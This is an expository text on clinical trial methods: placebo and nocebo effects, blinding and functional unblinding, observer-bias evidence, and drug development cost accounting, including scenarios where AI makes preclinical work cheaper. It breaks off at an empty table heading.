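In some diseases, a trial can measure both a patient's body and how the patient feels, and the two may not match. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) studied 46 people with stable asthma. It compared albuterol, a standard inhaled drug that opens the airways, with an inhaler containing no drug, fake acupuncture, and sitting in the waiting room with no treatment.

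Each patient received all four in random order, on visits three to seven days apart, and then repeated the set twice, for 12 visits in total. Comparing patients with themselves removes most of the differences between people, so a small trial can detect more than it otherwise could. Thirty-nine patients finished. At each visit, staff measured FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second, repeatedly over two hours. The patients also rated their own improvement on a visual analog scale from 0 to 10.

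MDedge, a medical news service, gives the lung results, including how often patients improved by at least 12%, a standard threshold for a response.

| Treatment | Average gain in FEV1 | Gained at least 12% | Improvement patients reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol | 20.1% | 77% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 18% | 21% |

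Albuterol improved lung function by 12.6 percentage points more than the placebo inhaler, which did hardly better than no treatment. In patients' reports of relief, however, the placebo inhaler beat no treatment by 24 points, and albuterol beat the placebo by only 5, a difference that chance could explain. A trial of this size that measured only reported relief would have failed to show that albuterol, a standard asthma drug, works.

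The FEV1 results for the three inactive treatments were within half a point of each other, so if hopeful patients blew harder, it made almost no difference. Patients' beliefs can therefore have little influence even on a test that depends on their effort.

Patients who got no treatment knew it, and the FDA warns that such patients may underreport any improvement. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore reflect their disappointment rather than relief from the inhaler. With 39 patients, the trial also could not show that albuterol and the placebo relieved symptoms equally, only that any difference was too small for it to detect.

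Wechsler and colleagues concluded that placebo effects in asthma can be clinically meaningful, but that patients' own reports can be unreliable. They suggested that trials using patient-reported endpoints may need an untreated group. *Dangerous placebo medicine in asthma* (2011), a post on the blog Respectful Insolence, took a harsher view, arguing that the placebos had done nothing for the disease. *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a comment from the US National Institutes of Health, named both better lung function and relief from the distress of restricted breathing as goals of treatment.

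FEV1 measures how narrow the airways are, and the rating measures how the patient thinks the last two hours went. Patients have good reason to want relief, and only they can say whether they got it. However, someone who feels fine while their airways are still narrow may delay using an inhaler that works, and severe asthma attacks can kill. For a drug meant to open the airways, patients should therefore care about lung function first and be cautious about relief without improved lung function. But in itching or migraine, the feeling is most of the disease, so a drug that improved a laboratory measure without easing the feeling would have failed.

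### Infection endpoints and exposure

Participants' behavior can affect a trial's results even when the sponsor chooses an objective endpoint, such as a blood test for a viral infection. The test result doesn't depend on effort or opinion, but people become infected only if they are exposed to the virus. Exposure depends on whom they live with, how they travel to work and, for HIV, whether their partners use condoms, so behavior would affect the outcome even if the test were perfect.

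Suppose a vaccine prevents 60% of infections. If 4% of the placebo group would catch the disease during the trial, a trial with 80% power needs about 740 people per group. If participants are more careful, or the outbreak fades, and only 1% would catch it, the trial needs about 3,030. The vaccine is equally effective in both cases, but the second trial must be about four times as large because fewer participants would catch the disease without the vaccine.

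As long as participants don't know which group they are in, exposure should be about the same in both, so the estimate that the vaccine prevents 60% of infections remains fair. If vaccinated people learn that they are protected and take more risks, the estimate will be too low. For example, if their exposure rose by half, they would have 0.4 × 1.5, or 60%, as many infections as the placebo group, and the vaccine would appear to prevent only 40%.

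Many vaccine trials also count only laboratory-confirmed illnesses and test participants only after they report symptoms. A participant with a mild cough who doesn't call the clinic isn't counted. If the vaccine makes illness milder without preventing infection, fewer vaccinated people will call, and the trial will record fewer cases among them. Doctors may want to know about that effect, but it is different from blocking infection. Testing everyone regularly, as in the HIV trials, avoids the problem but costs more.

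Exposure also complicates non-randomized comparisons, such as PURPOSE 1's comparison with the estimated background rate of HIV. The women who enrolled could have had more or less exposure than all the women screened, on whom the estimate was based. The finding that lenacapavir works does not rest on this estimate alone, because the trial also randomly assigned women to the daily pills, but the finding about the newer pill depends on it much more heavily.

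Behavior affects other objective endpoints in the same way. Blood sugar depends on what people eat, and weight depends on what other drugs they take, as in SYNCHRONIZE-1. Even death, at the top of the table, was much less common among men in the Coronary Drug Project who took their placebo capsules regularly than among those who did not.

When a trial counts infections, the sponsor can decide when to stop it without predicting exposure. Both versions of the vaccine trial above would record a little over 40 infections in total, because the power depends almost entirely on the number of infections and the vaccine's true efficacy. The sponsor can therefore run the trial until it has recorded that many. It still has to guess how many people to enroll and how many years to pay for.

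## Blinding, expectation and the placebo response

In the running example, 175 people take the drug and 175 take an inert copy, and nobody at the clinic knows who is taking which. To blind the trial, a factory has to make a placebo that looks and tastes like the drug, and a pharmacist who never meets the participants has to code the bottles. The sponsor then doesn't need to know what participants hope for, because their hopes should be the same in both groups.

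### How knowing the assignment changes a result

If everyone in a trial learned their assignment on the first day, participants on the drug might feel better, or say they did, because they expected to. Those on placebo might look for treatment elsewhere, as some participants in SYNCHRONIZE-1 did.

Staff might also treat the groups differently. A doctor who knows that a patient is on placebo may add a second blood-pressure drug, which would make the trial drug look weaker. If she gave extra advice about salt to patients on the trial drug, the drug would look stronger. Methodologists call such differences in care performance bias.

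Even if the groups received identical care, the person measuring the outcome could favor one of them. A nurse who expects the drug to work may accept a low reading from a patient taking it but repeat a high one. Trials can prevent this observer bias, also called detection bias, by blinding the nurse, even if the patient and doctor know the assignment.

Finally, people who know they are on placebo have less reason to stay in a trial. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which more people left the control group than the treatment group when participants were not blinded, which is uncommon in well-blinded trials.

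### What the placebo response contains

The placebo response is the change in the placebo group, whatever caused it. Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, analyzed a Spanish trial in 98 people with chronic low back pain. Half received 12 sessions of spinal manipulation, and half received a sham version with gentler thrusts to the buttocks. On a scale from 0 to 100, average pain fell from about 48 to 16 in the treated group and from 46 to 28 in the sham group. The sham group improved more than half as much as the treated group, but belief in the sham may not have caused all of that improvement.

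Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean. Trials usually admit people whose symptoms or readings are bad on the day of screening, and some of those people are having an unusually bad day. If nobody's underlying condition changes, the expected fall at the next reading is

fall = (1 − r) × (average of those admitted − average of all candidates)

where r is the correlation between two readings from the same person. Suppose candidates for the blood-pressure trial average 140 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 10 and an r of 0.7, and the trial admits only those at 150 or above. By the bell curve, those admitted average about 155.3. At the next visit they will average about 150.7, a fall of 4.6 mmHg, although nobody has treated them. The drug itself lowers blood pressure by only 3.

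Natural recovery adds to this. Back pain comes and goes, and people tend to look for treatment or a trial when it is at its worst. Patients' reports can also change while their illness stays the same. A candidate may exaggerate symptoms to get into the trial and describe them honestly afterwards, or tell a friendly nurse that the treatment is helping.

To isolate the effect of expectation itself, researchers need a third group that gets no treatment, as in the albuterol trial.

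In a blinded trial, the placebo response should be about the same in both groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But it can mean the trial needs more people. Suppose a drug cures half the patients who would otherwise stay ill. If 20% of the placebo group recover anyway, 60% of the drug group will recover, and a trial with 80% power needs about 20 people per group. If 60% recover on placebo, the drug raises recovery only to 80%, and the trial needs about 79 per group.

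### Statins and the SAMSON trial

Expectation can also cause harm, known as the nocebo effect. Statins are a clear example, because many people stop taking these cholesterol-lowering drugs after muscle pain and other symptoms. The SAMSON trial, which Howard, Wood and colleagues reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (2021), recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks of starting them.

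Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained atorvastatin (a common statin), four contained placebo tablets and four were empty, in random order. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a smartphone. They could see when a bottle was empty, but they could not tell the statin from the placebo.

| Month | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| Empty bottle | 8.0 |
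| Placebo tablets | 15.4 |
| Atorvastatin | 16.3 |

Taking a placebo raised the symptom score by 7.4 points and taking the statin raised it by 8.3, so about 90% of the extra symptoms in statin months also appeared with an inert tablet. The 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. Roughly half the score in statin months came from symptoms people had anyway, and most of the rest came from taking a tablet they thought might be a statin.

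These people's symptoms were real. They felt worse when they took statins and better when they stopped, but the same thing happened with the placebo. Without the placebo months, neither they nor their doctors could have discovered this. Six months after the trial, half of the participants were taking a statin again.

SAMSON tested only one dose, in a small group whose symptoms had started quickly, and a few people could really be sensitive to the drug without changing the average much. Participants may also have rated their symptoms lower in empty-bottle months because they knew they were taking no tablets. The trial provides little evidence about rare muscle damage, which a doctor can detect with a blood test.

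Without a placebo group, researchers would attribute nearly all of these symptoms to the drug. Even with one, people in both groups may stop taking their tablets because of nocebo symptoms, and those who stop the real drug dilute its measured benefit, as missed doses do.

### When participants guess correctly

Side effects can also reveal the assignment. If the drug causes nausea and the placebo doesn't, a participant who feels sick can work out which one she is taking. This is called functional unblinding, and it can happen even when the tablets are perfectly matched.

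Investigators can check for it by asking participants to guess. The Bang blinding index summarizes the answers for each group separately:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / everyone in the group

If 60 of 100 people guess correctly, 20 guess incorrectly and 20 are unsure, the index is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. The answers would be the same if 40 people knew their assignment and the other 60 split evenly between right, wrong and unsure. An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed incorrectly, and 0 is what blind guessing would produce.

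Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, asked 278 women who were trying to conceive to guess whether they had received a real or a sham procedure. The real procedure scrapes the lining of the womb, while the sham used the same instrument without entering the womb. The real procedure hurt more (4.5 against 1.4 on a 10-point scale), and 67% of women bled after it, compared with 16% after the sham. The table compares their guesses with those from the back-pain trial, which did not offer "unsure" as an answer.

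| Group | Correct | Incorrect | Unsure | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 89 | 18 | 32 | 0.51 |
| Sham scratching | 72 | 40 | 27 | 0.23 |
| Spinal manipulation | 38 | 11 | | 0.55 |
| Sham manipulation | 14 | 35 | | −0.43 |

In the scratching trials, both indexes are above zero, so women in both groups had some idea of what they had received. In the back-pain trial, the two indexes nearly cancel because most people in both groups, 78% of the treated group and 71% of the sham group, believed they had received the real treatment. Gevers-Montoro and colleagues call this wishful thinking. Blinding still worked in the sense that matters most, since similar proportions of each group held this belief.

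Participants can also guess their treatment from the result. Lensen and colleagues asked some women to guess soon after the procedure and others after three months, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among the women in the scratching group who were asked late, all nine who were pregnant guessed that they had had the real procedure, compared with 29 of the 57 who were not. Scratching did not improve the chance of pregnancy in these trials, so the pregnant women had apparently inferred their treatment from the pregnancy. Similarly, participants in a trial of a drug that works may guess correctly because they got better, so a high index at the end doesn't prove that side effects revealed the treatment.

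This makes it risky to split a trial's results by what participants guessed. In the back-pain trial, manipulation beat the sham by 27 points among people who guessed correctly and by 3 among those who guessed wrongly. A gap like this can arise even if belief has no effect, so it doesn't show that belief produced most of the benefit. Suppose a drug does nothing, half of each group improves by luck, and people guess "drug" if they improved and "placebo" if they didn't. Everyone who guesses correctly in the drug group has improved, and nobody who guesses correctly in the placebo group has, so the drug looks perfectly effective among correct guessers. Among those who guess wrongly, the results are reversed and the drug looks harmful.

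Statisticians call this collider bias. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, show that splitting patients by which treatment they believe they received can even make a very beneficial treatment look harmful. The paper is about psychedelics, the extreme case, because hardly anyone can mistake a hallucinogenic trip for a placebo. Before the FDA rejected MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2024, its advisers raised concerns about functional unblinding and expectation. Loewinger and colleagues point out that randomization still works in such a trial. The difference between the groups is a real effect of being given the drug, but some of it may come from patients' expectations rather than the drug's pharmacology.

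### Amyloid antibodies

Most drugs give participants weaker clues than a hallucination does. The antibodies lecanemab, donanemab and aducanumab remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. They also often cause swelling or small bleeds visible on brain scans, called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). Most people with ARIA have no symptoms, but the trial protocols often required extra scans or a pause in treatment, so participants and their families could tell that they were probably on the drug.

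Wolters and Labrecque (2024), in *Potential impact of unblinding on observed treatment effects in Alzheimer's disease trials*, asked how strong the effect of this knowledge would have to be to explain the drugs' whole benefit. Let B be the drug's biological effect, U the effect of knowing one is on the drug, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of the drug and placebo groups who had ARIA. If everyone with ARIA believes they are on the drug and nobody else does, then

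difference between groups = B + U × (p₁ − p₀)

If the drug has no biological effect, B is zero and U must equal the difference divided by (p₁ − p₀). For lecanemab, U would then be 0.45 / (0.215 − 0.095), or about 3.8 points on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale that a clinician scores after interviewing the patient and someone who knows them well.

| Drug | Decline on placebo over 18 months | Decline the drug prevented | ARIA, drug and placebo | U needed to explain all of the benefit |
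|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1.66 | 0.45 | 21.5%, 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Donanemab | 2.42 | 0.70 | 36.8%, 14.9% | 3.2 |
| Aducanumab | 1.74 | 0.39 | 44%, 8.8% | 1.1 |

For lecanemab and donanemab, knowing about the treatment would have to leave patients better than when they started, which is hard to believe. For aducanumab, it would have to prevent about 60% of the decline. That is still a lot, but the trial's result was imprecise, and a U of only 0.2 would be enough at the low end of its confidence interval.

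Infusion reactions such as fever and chills, which affected 26.4% of the lecanemab group and 7.4% of the placebo group, may have revealed more assignments. If nobody had both a reaction and ARIA, and each always revealed the drug, the U needed for lecanemab would fall to about 1.5, which is nearly as large as the whole decline on placebo. But Wolters and Labrecque estimate that only about 70% of ARIA cases in the lecanemab and aducanumab trials revealed the assignment, which would raise the U needed.

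They conclude that unblinding probably can't explain all of the benefit of lecanemab or donanemab, but may explain a significant share of the benefit of those two drugs and of aducanumab. That share depends on U, which nobody has measured. If U were half a point, unblinding would account for about 13% of lecanemab's benefit, 16% of donanemab's and 45% of aducanumab's.

The companies tried to rule out the problem by excluding participants' scores from the time they were unblinded onward, and the results barely changed. Wolters and Labrecque object that this removes the people with the most side effects, mostly from the drug group, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

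### Do unblinded trials exaggerate?

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of blinding directly, and their results conflict. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Both assessors judged the same patients, 4,391 in all, so differences between trials could not explain any difference between their judgments.

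They compared the assessors using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. Odds ratios from unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from blinded assessors. For example, if 30% of control patients fail and a blinded assessor finds that 23% of treated patients fail, an unblinded assessor would find about 16%.

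It took little cheating or disagreement to produce this bias. The blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias in the typical trial. The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded ones in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, published by the same group in 2013, repeated the analysis for rating scales. In 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% of the effect that blinded assessors found. If the drug in the running example did nothing, a bias of that size would give the trial about a 58% chance of a significant result in the drug's favor. But only five of the 16 trials tested drugs. The rest tested surgery or other procedures,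 where the person who treated the patient may care more about the result.

By contrast, the MetaBLIND study found no average difference in estimated treatment effects between blinded and unblinded trials. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of trial within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question and together covered 1,153 trials. The result held for blinding of patients, of staff and of assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of blinding, including MetaBLIND, and found that unblinded trials modestly exaggerated treatment effects.

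In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better without blinding.

| Comparison | Design | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) | Same patients, 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Assessors, Pitre and colleagues | Within trials, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Assessors, Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
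| Assessors with subjective outcomes, MetaBLIND | Between trials, 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Patients, Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Patients with patient-reported outcomes, MetaBLIND | Between trials, 132 trials | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |

A true ratio of about 0.9 for assessors would fit both MetaBLIND and the 2012 review, but the two results would lead a sponsor to opposite decisions about paying for blinding. Mixing objective and subjective outcomes does not explain MetaBLIND's result, because its assessor figure covers only outcomes that involve judgment. For the most subjective of these, the ratio was 1.10, which is in the opposite direction from what observer bias predicts. Pitre and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because they rated nearly all of the studies they combined as probably or definitely at high risk of bias.

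Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones could miss a real effect of blinding. Investigators may take more care to blind the trials most open to bias, leaving unblinded those less open to it. Some trials that count as blinded will have had functional unblinding, and MetaBLIND grouped trials with unclear reporting with the unblinded ones. People who join the two kinds of trial may also differ, as researchers found when they ran blind and non-blind trials of hormone therapy side by side in Estonia (*Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel*).

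An average across all outcomes can hide an effect on subjective ones. Suppose lack of blinding exaggerates pain relief by half a standard deviation and has no effect on blood tests or deaths. If one trial in ten measures pain, the average exaggeration is only 0.05 standard deviations. MetaBLIND analyzed patient-reported outcomes separately, but that left only 132 trials. Patients were blinded in 33 of the 132, and eight of the 132 measured pain. Biases in opposite directions also cancel in an average, and in the 2012 review the ratios for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

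Researchers find larger effects of unblinding when they randomly assign which participants will know their treatment. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which unblinded participants' reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect of the drug in the running example. According to Pitre and colleagues, the trials behind this kind of comparison tested complementary or alternative treatments, whose users may have unusually high hopes.

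Results from single fields are mixed too. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) examined 540 dental trials. It found effects 0.19 standard deviations larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded, but no clear difference for assessor blinding alone. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* that open and blinded trials comparing two antipsychotics generally agreed. Participants in those trials knew they would get a real drug either way, so their expectations may have differed little between groups.

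*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports odds ratios for harm about a third lower in trials that did not blind participants. SAMSON suggests that people who know they are on a drug will report more harm from it, which should have made the odds ratios higher in those trials. The gap between blinded and unblinded trials was almost the same for objective and subjective harms. Participants' beliefs should have affected subjective harms more, so the unblinded trials probably differed in other ways as well.

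Comparisons within trials deserve more weight for a sponsor choosing how to run one trial, because they hold the patients and the treatment constant. They show that knowing which treatment a patient was assigned can bias a judgment, sometimes badly, but the MetaBLIND result gives reason to doubt that this happens in the typical trial.

### Remedies and their limits

One way to prevent functional unblinding is an active placebo, a substance that imitates the drug's side effects without treating the disease. A dry mouth is fairly easy to imitate, but brain swelling is not, and causing it in the control group would be unethical. For the amyloid trials, Wolters and Labrecque mention a simpler option, which is to invite someone on placebo for an extra scan whenever ARIA leads to one for someone on the drug. An extra scan would then no longer suggest that a participant was on the drug, but a headache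 or a fever still could.

An active placebo can also create its own expectations. Loewinger and colleagues imagine a control drug that imitates the treatment so well that participants can't tell which one they received, but that makes people feel miserable. Those on the control then expect to get worse, so the treatment may look better than it is.

Using a separate assessor is simpler. One doctor treats the patient and sees the side effects, while another, who knows nothing about the treatment or the side effects, takes the measurements. For scans and photographs, the assessor can work in another city. This removes observer bias but not the effect of the patient's expectations, which still matters for outcomes such as pain that patients rate themselves. A separate assessor only partly protects the dementia scale, because the clinician who scores it relies on a relative who may know about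 the extra scans.

Asking participants to guess which treatment they received detects unblinding but does not prevent it. Investigators who ask early miss the effect of later clues, while those who ask late collect guesses based on whether the treatment worked. Asking repeatedly may encourage participants to investigate. The answers were fairly stable in the scratching trials, where 75% of the 113 women who guessed twice gave the same answer both times. But a blinding index of 0.5 does not measure how far the trial's result has moved, since unblinded participants may have no influence on a blood test run by a machine.

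Loewinger and colleagues recommend estimating the drug's effect apart from expectation by asking what the difference between the groups would be if everyone had the same hopes. An analyst can estimate this from an ordinary trial only by measuring everything that affects both participants' hopes and their outcomes, including their hopes before the trial and how the treatment felt. Software can do the analysis from the numbers alone, but choosing what to measure requires knowledge of people. The alternative is to randomize hope as well as the drug, by having a trusted doctor encourage half of each group and speak neutrally to the other half. Loewinger and colleagues offer this mainly as a thought experiment, since doctors can't set a patient's hopes exactly and it might be unethical to try.

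## The share of cost and time that falls after preclinical work

Missed doses, dropout and unreliable scores make trials larger or longer, so how much they add to the cost of drug development depends on how much of it consists of trials. Preclinical work accounts for 7% of the cost of a new drug under one accounting method and 40% under another, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The paper's cost model, built with the US Department of Health and Human Services, uses trial costs from contracts that companies negotiated between 2000 and 2018, while most earlier studies relied on totals that companies reported themselves. Its figures are in 2018 dollars.

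### The bill for one successful drug

The cheapest way to count is to follow one drug that never fails and add up what its company pays. The cost of each phase is the number of trials, multiplied by the people in each trial and the cost per person. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, the fuller report on the same model, give these averages:

| Phase | Trials per drug | People per trial | Cost per person | Cost of the phase |
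|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1.71 | 51 | $81,338 | $7.1 million |
| Phase 2 | 1.52 | 235 | $58,618 | $21.0 million |
| Phase 3 | 2.66 | 630 | $53,180 | $89.3 million |

The three phases cost $117.4 million and involve about 2,100 people. The cost per person covers the whole trial, including the staff who run the sites and check the data. Preclinical work adds $11.8 million, the FDA's application fee adds $2.6 million, and Phase 4 studies, which the company runs after approval, add $40.9 million. Preclinical work makes up 7% of the $172.7 million total, and Phases 1 to 3 make up 68%. Without Phase 4, the share for Phases 1 to 3 rises to 89%.

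### Adding the failures

Most candidates fail, and revenue from the drugs that succeed has to cover the cost of the failures. Across all diseases, Sertkaya and Berger use transition probabilities (the chance that a candidate in one stage moves on to the next) of 0.68 from preclinical work to Phase 1, 0.602 from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 0.359 from Phase 2 to Phase 3, 0.655 from Phase 3 to an application, and 0.883 from application to approval. At these rates, of 100 candidates that start preclinical work, 68 reach Phase 1, about 41 reach Phase 2, about 15 reach Phase 3, and about 8.5 reach the market.

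An analyst accounts for failures by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a candidate starting that stage will eventually win approval. For Phase 2, that chance is 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883, or 20.8%. A company therefore puts an average of 4.8 drugs through Phase 2 for each one approved, so a phase that costs $21 million per drug costs about $101 million per approval.

| Stage | Cost for one drug | Chance of approval from the start of the stage | Drugs needed per approval | Cost per approval |
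|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $11.8 million | 8.5% | 11.8 | $139.1 million |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 12.5% | 8.0 | $57.1 million |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 20.8% | 4.8 | $100.9 million |
| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 57.8% | 1.7 | $154.3 million |

Phase 3 costs nearly 13 times as much as Phase 1 for a single drug, but less than three times as much per approval, because many more drugs enter Phase 1 than Phase 3. Phases 1 to 3 together cost about $312 million per approval. That is 61% of the $515.8 million total, which also includes preclinical work (27%), FDA review and Phase 4.

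The FDA fee in this total looks like a mistake. The published totals imply that it costs $23.6 million per approval in every disease area, but dividing the $2.6 million fee by the 0.883 chance of approval gives only $2.9 million. Dividing it by 0.11, the model's rate for the cost of capital, gives $23.6 million. Correcting this would raise the preclinical share by about one percentage point, to 28%.

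### Adding the cost of capital

A company that spends a dollar on chemistry today may wait almost ten years for any sales. Its investors could have earned a return elsewhere in that time, and economists count the return they gave up as a cost. Sertkaya and colleagues use a rate of 11% a year above inflation. If a stage begins b years before approval and ends e years before it, and the company spends evenly throughout, each dollar grows on average by

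multiplier = (e^(rb) − e^(re)) / (r(b − e))

where r is 0.11 and the e raised to a power is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Preclinical work begins 9.8 years before approval and ends 7.2 years before it, so each dollar counts as $2.54. A dollar spent in Phase 3 has much less time to grow and counts as $1.24.

| Stage | Cost per approval | Multiplier | With the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
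| Preclinical | $139 million | 2.54 | $354 million |
| Phase 1 | $57 million | 1.94 | $111 million |
| Phase 2 | $101 million | 1.62 | $164 million |
| Phase 3 | $154 million | 1.24 | $192 million |
| FDA review | $24 million | 1.08 | $25 million |
| Phase 4 | $41 million | 0.85 | $35 million |

The last column adds up to within $2 million of the published total of $879.3 million. That total is the expected capitalized cost per approved drug, which includes the cost of failures and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. Preclinical work accounts for 40% of it and Phases 1 to 3 for 53%.

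| Method of accounting | Preclinical | Phases 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One successful drug, cash only | 7% | 68% |
| Capital added, failures left out | 13% | 70% |
| Failures added, capital left out | 27% | 61% |
| Failures and capital added | 40% | 53% |

The right row depends on the question. A company arranging a bank loan for one promising drug cares most about the cash in the first row. A government estimating the cost of a steady supply of new drugs has to include the failures. Including the cost of capital is more disputed. Critics whom Sertkaya and Berger quote argue that forgone profits should not be added, because research is a regular business cost that drug companies pay out of current sales. The usual reply is that capital is scarce and the company could have put it to another use, whatever its source.

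The preclinical share also depends on the cost of capital, because a higher rate raises the cost of early work most. Published estimates of the industry's rate range from 8.1% to 14.5%, which give preclinical shares of 37% and 45% of total capitalized cost.

### The preclinical figure is an assumption

Sertkaya and Berger had contracts and trial records for the clinical phases but none for preclinical work. Companies have long said that they cannot easily assign early research costs to particular compounds. Sertkaya and Berger therefore assumed that preclinical spending per approval was 44.6% of clinical spending, before the cost of capital. They took this ratio from a 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues, which put preclinical costs at $430 million and clinical costs at $965 million per approved drug, in 2013 dollars.

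The $139 million in the tables above is thus 44.6% of $312 million. The $11.8 million per candidate is that $139 million multiplied by the 8.5% chance of success, so neither figure is a measurement. The 40% share partly restates the 44.6% ratio. It would hardly change if trials cost twice as much, because the preclinical estimate would also double.

DiMasi and colleagues relied on data volunteered by anonymous companies, and Sertkaya and Berger note that nobody has published the full details of how they calculated the ratio. The preclinical share of expected capitalized cost would fall from 40% to 25% if the true ratio were half as large, and rise to 50% if it were one and a half times as large.

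The little direct evidence available suggests a lower figure. A 2012 study by the Tufts center put the preclinical cost of a development program at $7.2 million. Using that instead of $11.8 million would make the preclinical share about 29%. But about half of the $7.2 million went to chemistry and manufacturing and nearly a quarter to toxicology, so the study may have left out much of the search for a target and a compound. An AI that designs molecules would help most with that search.

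The model also leaves out some costs, including those of developing manufacturing methods and building factories. Sertkaya and Berger say these could be significant. They are not counted on either side of the comparison, but an AI with knowledge of chemistry and none of psychology might well reduce them.

### Free preclinical work, or a better Phase 2

Suppose an AI system did all preclinical work instantly and at no cost, and its candidates were as good as today's. The expected capitalized cost would fall by $354 million, or 40%, to about $525 million. Under these assumptions, cheaper and faster preclinical work could save no more than that. The trials would cost as much as before, because the capital charge on them runs from the day the money is spent to the day of approval. A company could also start selling the drug 31 months earlier, a benefit that a cost model does not include.

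Suppose instead that preclinical work takes as long and costs as much per candidate as it does now, but twice as many drugs succeed in Phase 2, so the probability of moving on to Phase 3 rises from 0.359 to 0.718. Half as many drugs then have to enter Phases 1 and 2 for each approval, which cuts Phase 1 spending per approval from $57 million to $29 million and Phase 2 spending from $101 million to $50 million. Phase 3 spending stays at $154 million, because a drug that enters Phase 3 is no more likely to succeed than before. Before the cost of capital, clinical spending per approval falls by a quarter, from about $312 million to $233 million.

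The company also needs only half as many preclinical candidates, and it saves more on these than on the trials. If each candidate still costs $11.8 million, the expected capitalized cost would be about $565 million.

| Scenario | Clinical spending per approval, before capital cost | Expected capitalized cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $312 million | $879 million | |
| Free and instant preclinical work | $312 million | $525 million | 40% |
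| Phase 2 success doubled | $233 million | $565 million | 36% |
| Both | $233 million | $388 million | 56% |

Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would be worth almost as much as eliminating the cost of preclinical work. Whether better molecules could do that depends on why drugs fail in Phase 2.

An even more extreme case is a company whose candidates never fail at any stage. Its expected capitalized cost would be about $226 million, roughly a quarter of today's. Phases 1 to 3 would make up 70% of that, because even a perfect drug has to go through trials. As the science improves, trials in people account for a larger share of the remaining cost.

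Participants' behavior adds to that cost. A trial with 70% adherence needs about twice as many people as one with full adherence. If a sponsor doubled the size of its Phase 3 trials for this reason and the cost per person stayed the same, the model's estimate of expected capitalized cost would rise by $192 million, or 22%. That probably overstates the increase, since some trial costs do not grow with enrollment.

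Delay is expensive even when the trial costs no more to run. In the recruitment example, a fall in the consent rate from 72% to 50% added nine months to enrollment. The same delay in Phase 3 would make the company wait longer for a return on the money it had already spent, adding about $63 million, or 7%, to the cost.

Running trials differently might also save money. Sertkaya and Berger asked a small panel of experts how various changes would affect the cost, length and success of each stage, and put the answers into the model. Simpler protocols with fewer amendments would cut the expected capitalized cost by 22.2%, and using electronic health records for recruitment and data collection would cut it by 13.6%. Better interactions with the FDA would cut it the most, by 27.1%. These savings overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The estimates also rest on opinion, and Sertkaya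 and Berger warn that each expert may have imagined a different version of the same change. Still, the estimated saving from simpler protocols is more than half of what would be saved if preclinical work cost nothing.

### Other estimates of the total

Cost estimates vary with the data used. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) uses the spending on individual drugs that companies reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This was available for 63 of the 355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025), from the US research institute RAND, compares companies' total research spending with the number of patient-months in their trials, where one patient-month is one person in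 a trial for one month. Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,475 of spending, and the study applied this figure to the trials of 38 drugs approved in 2019.

| Study | Drugs | Cost of capital | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
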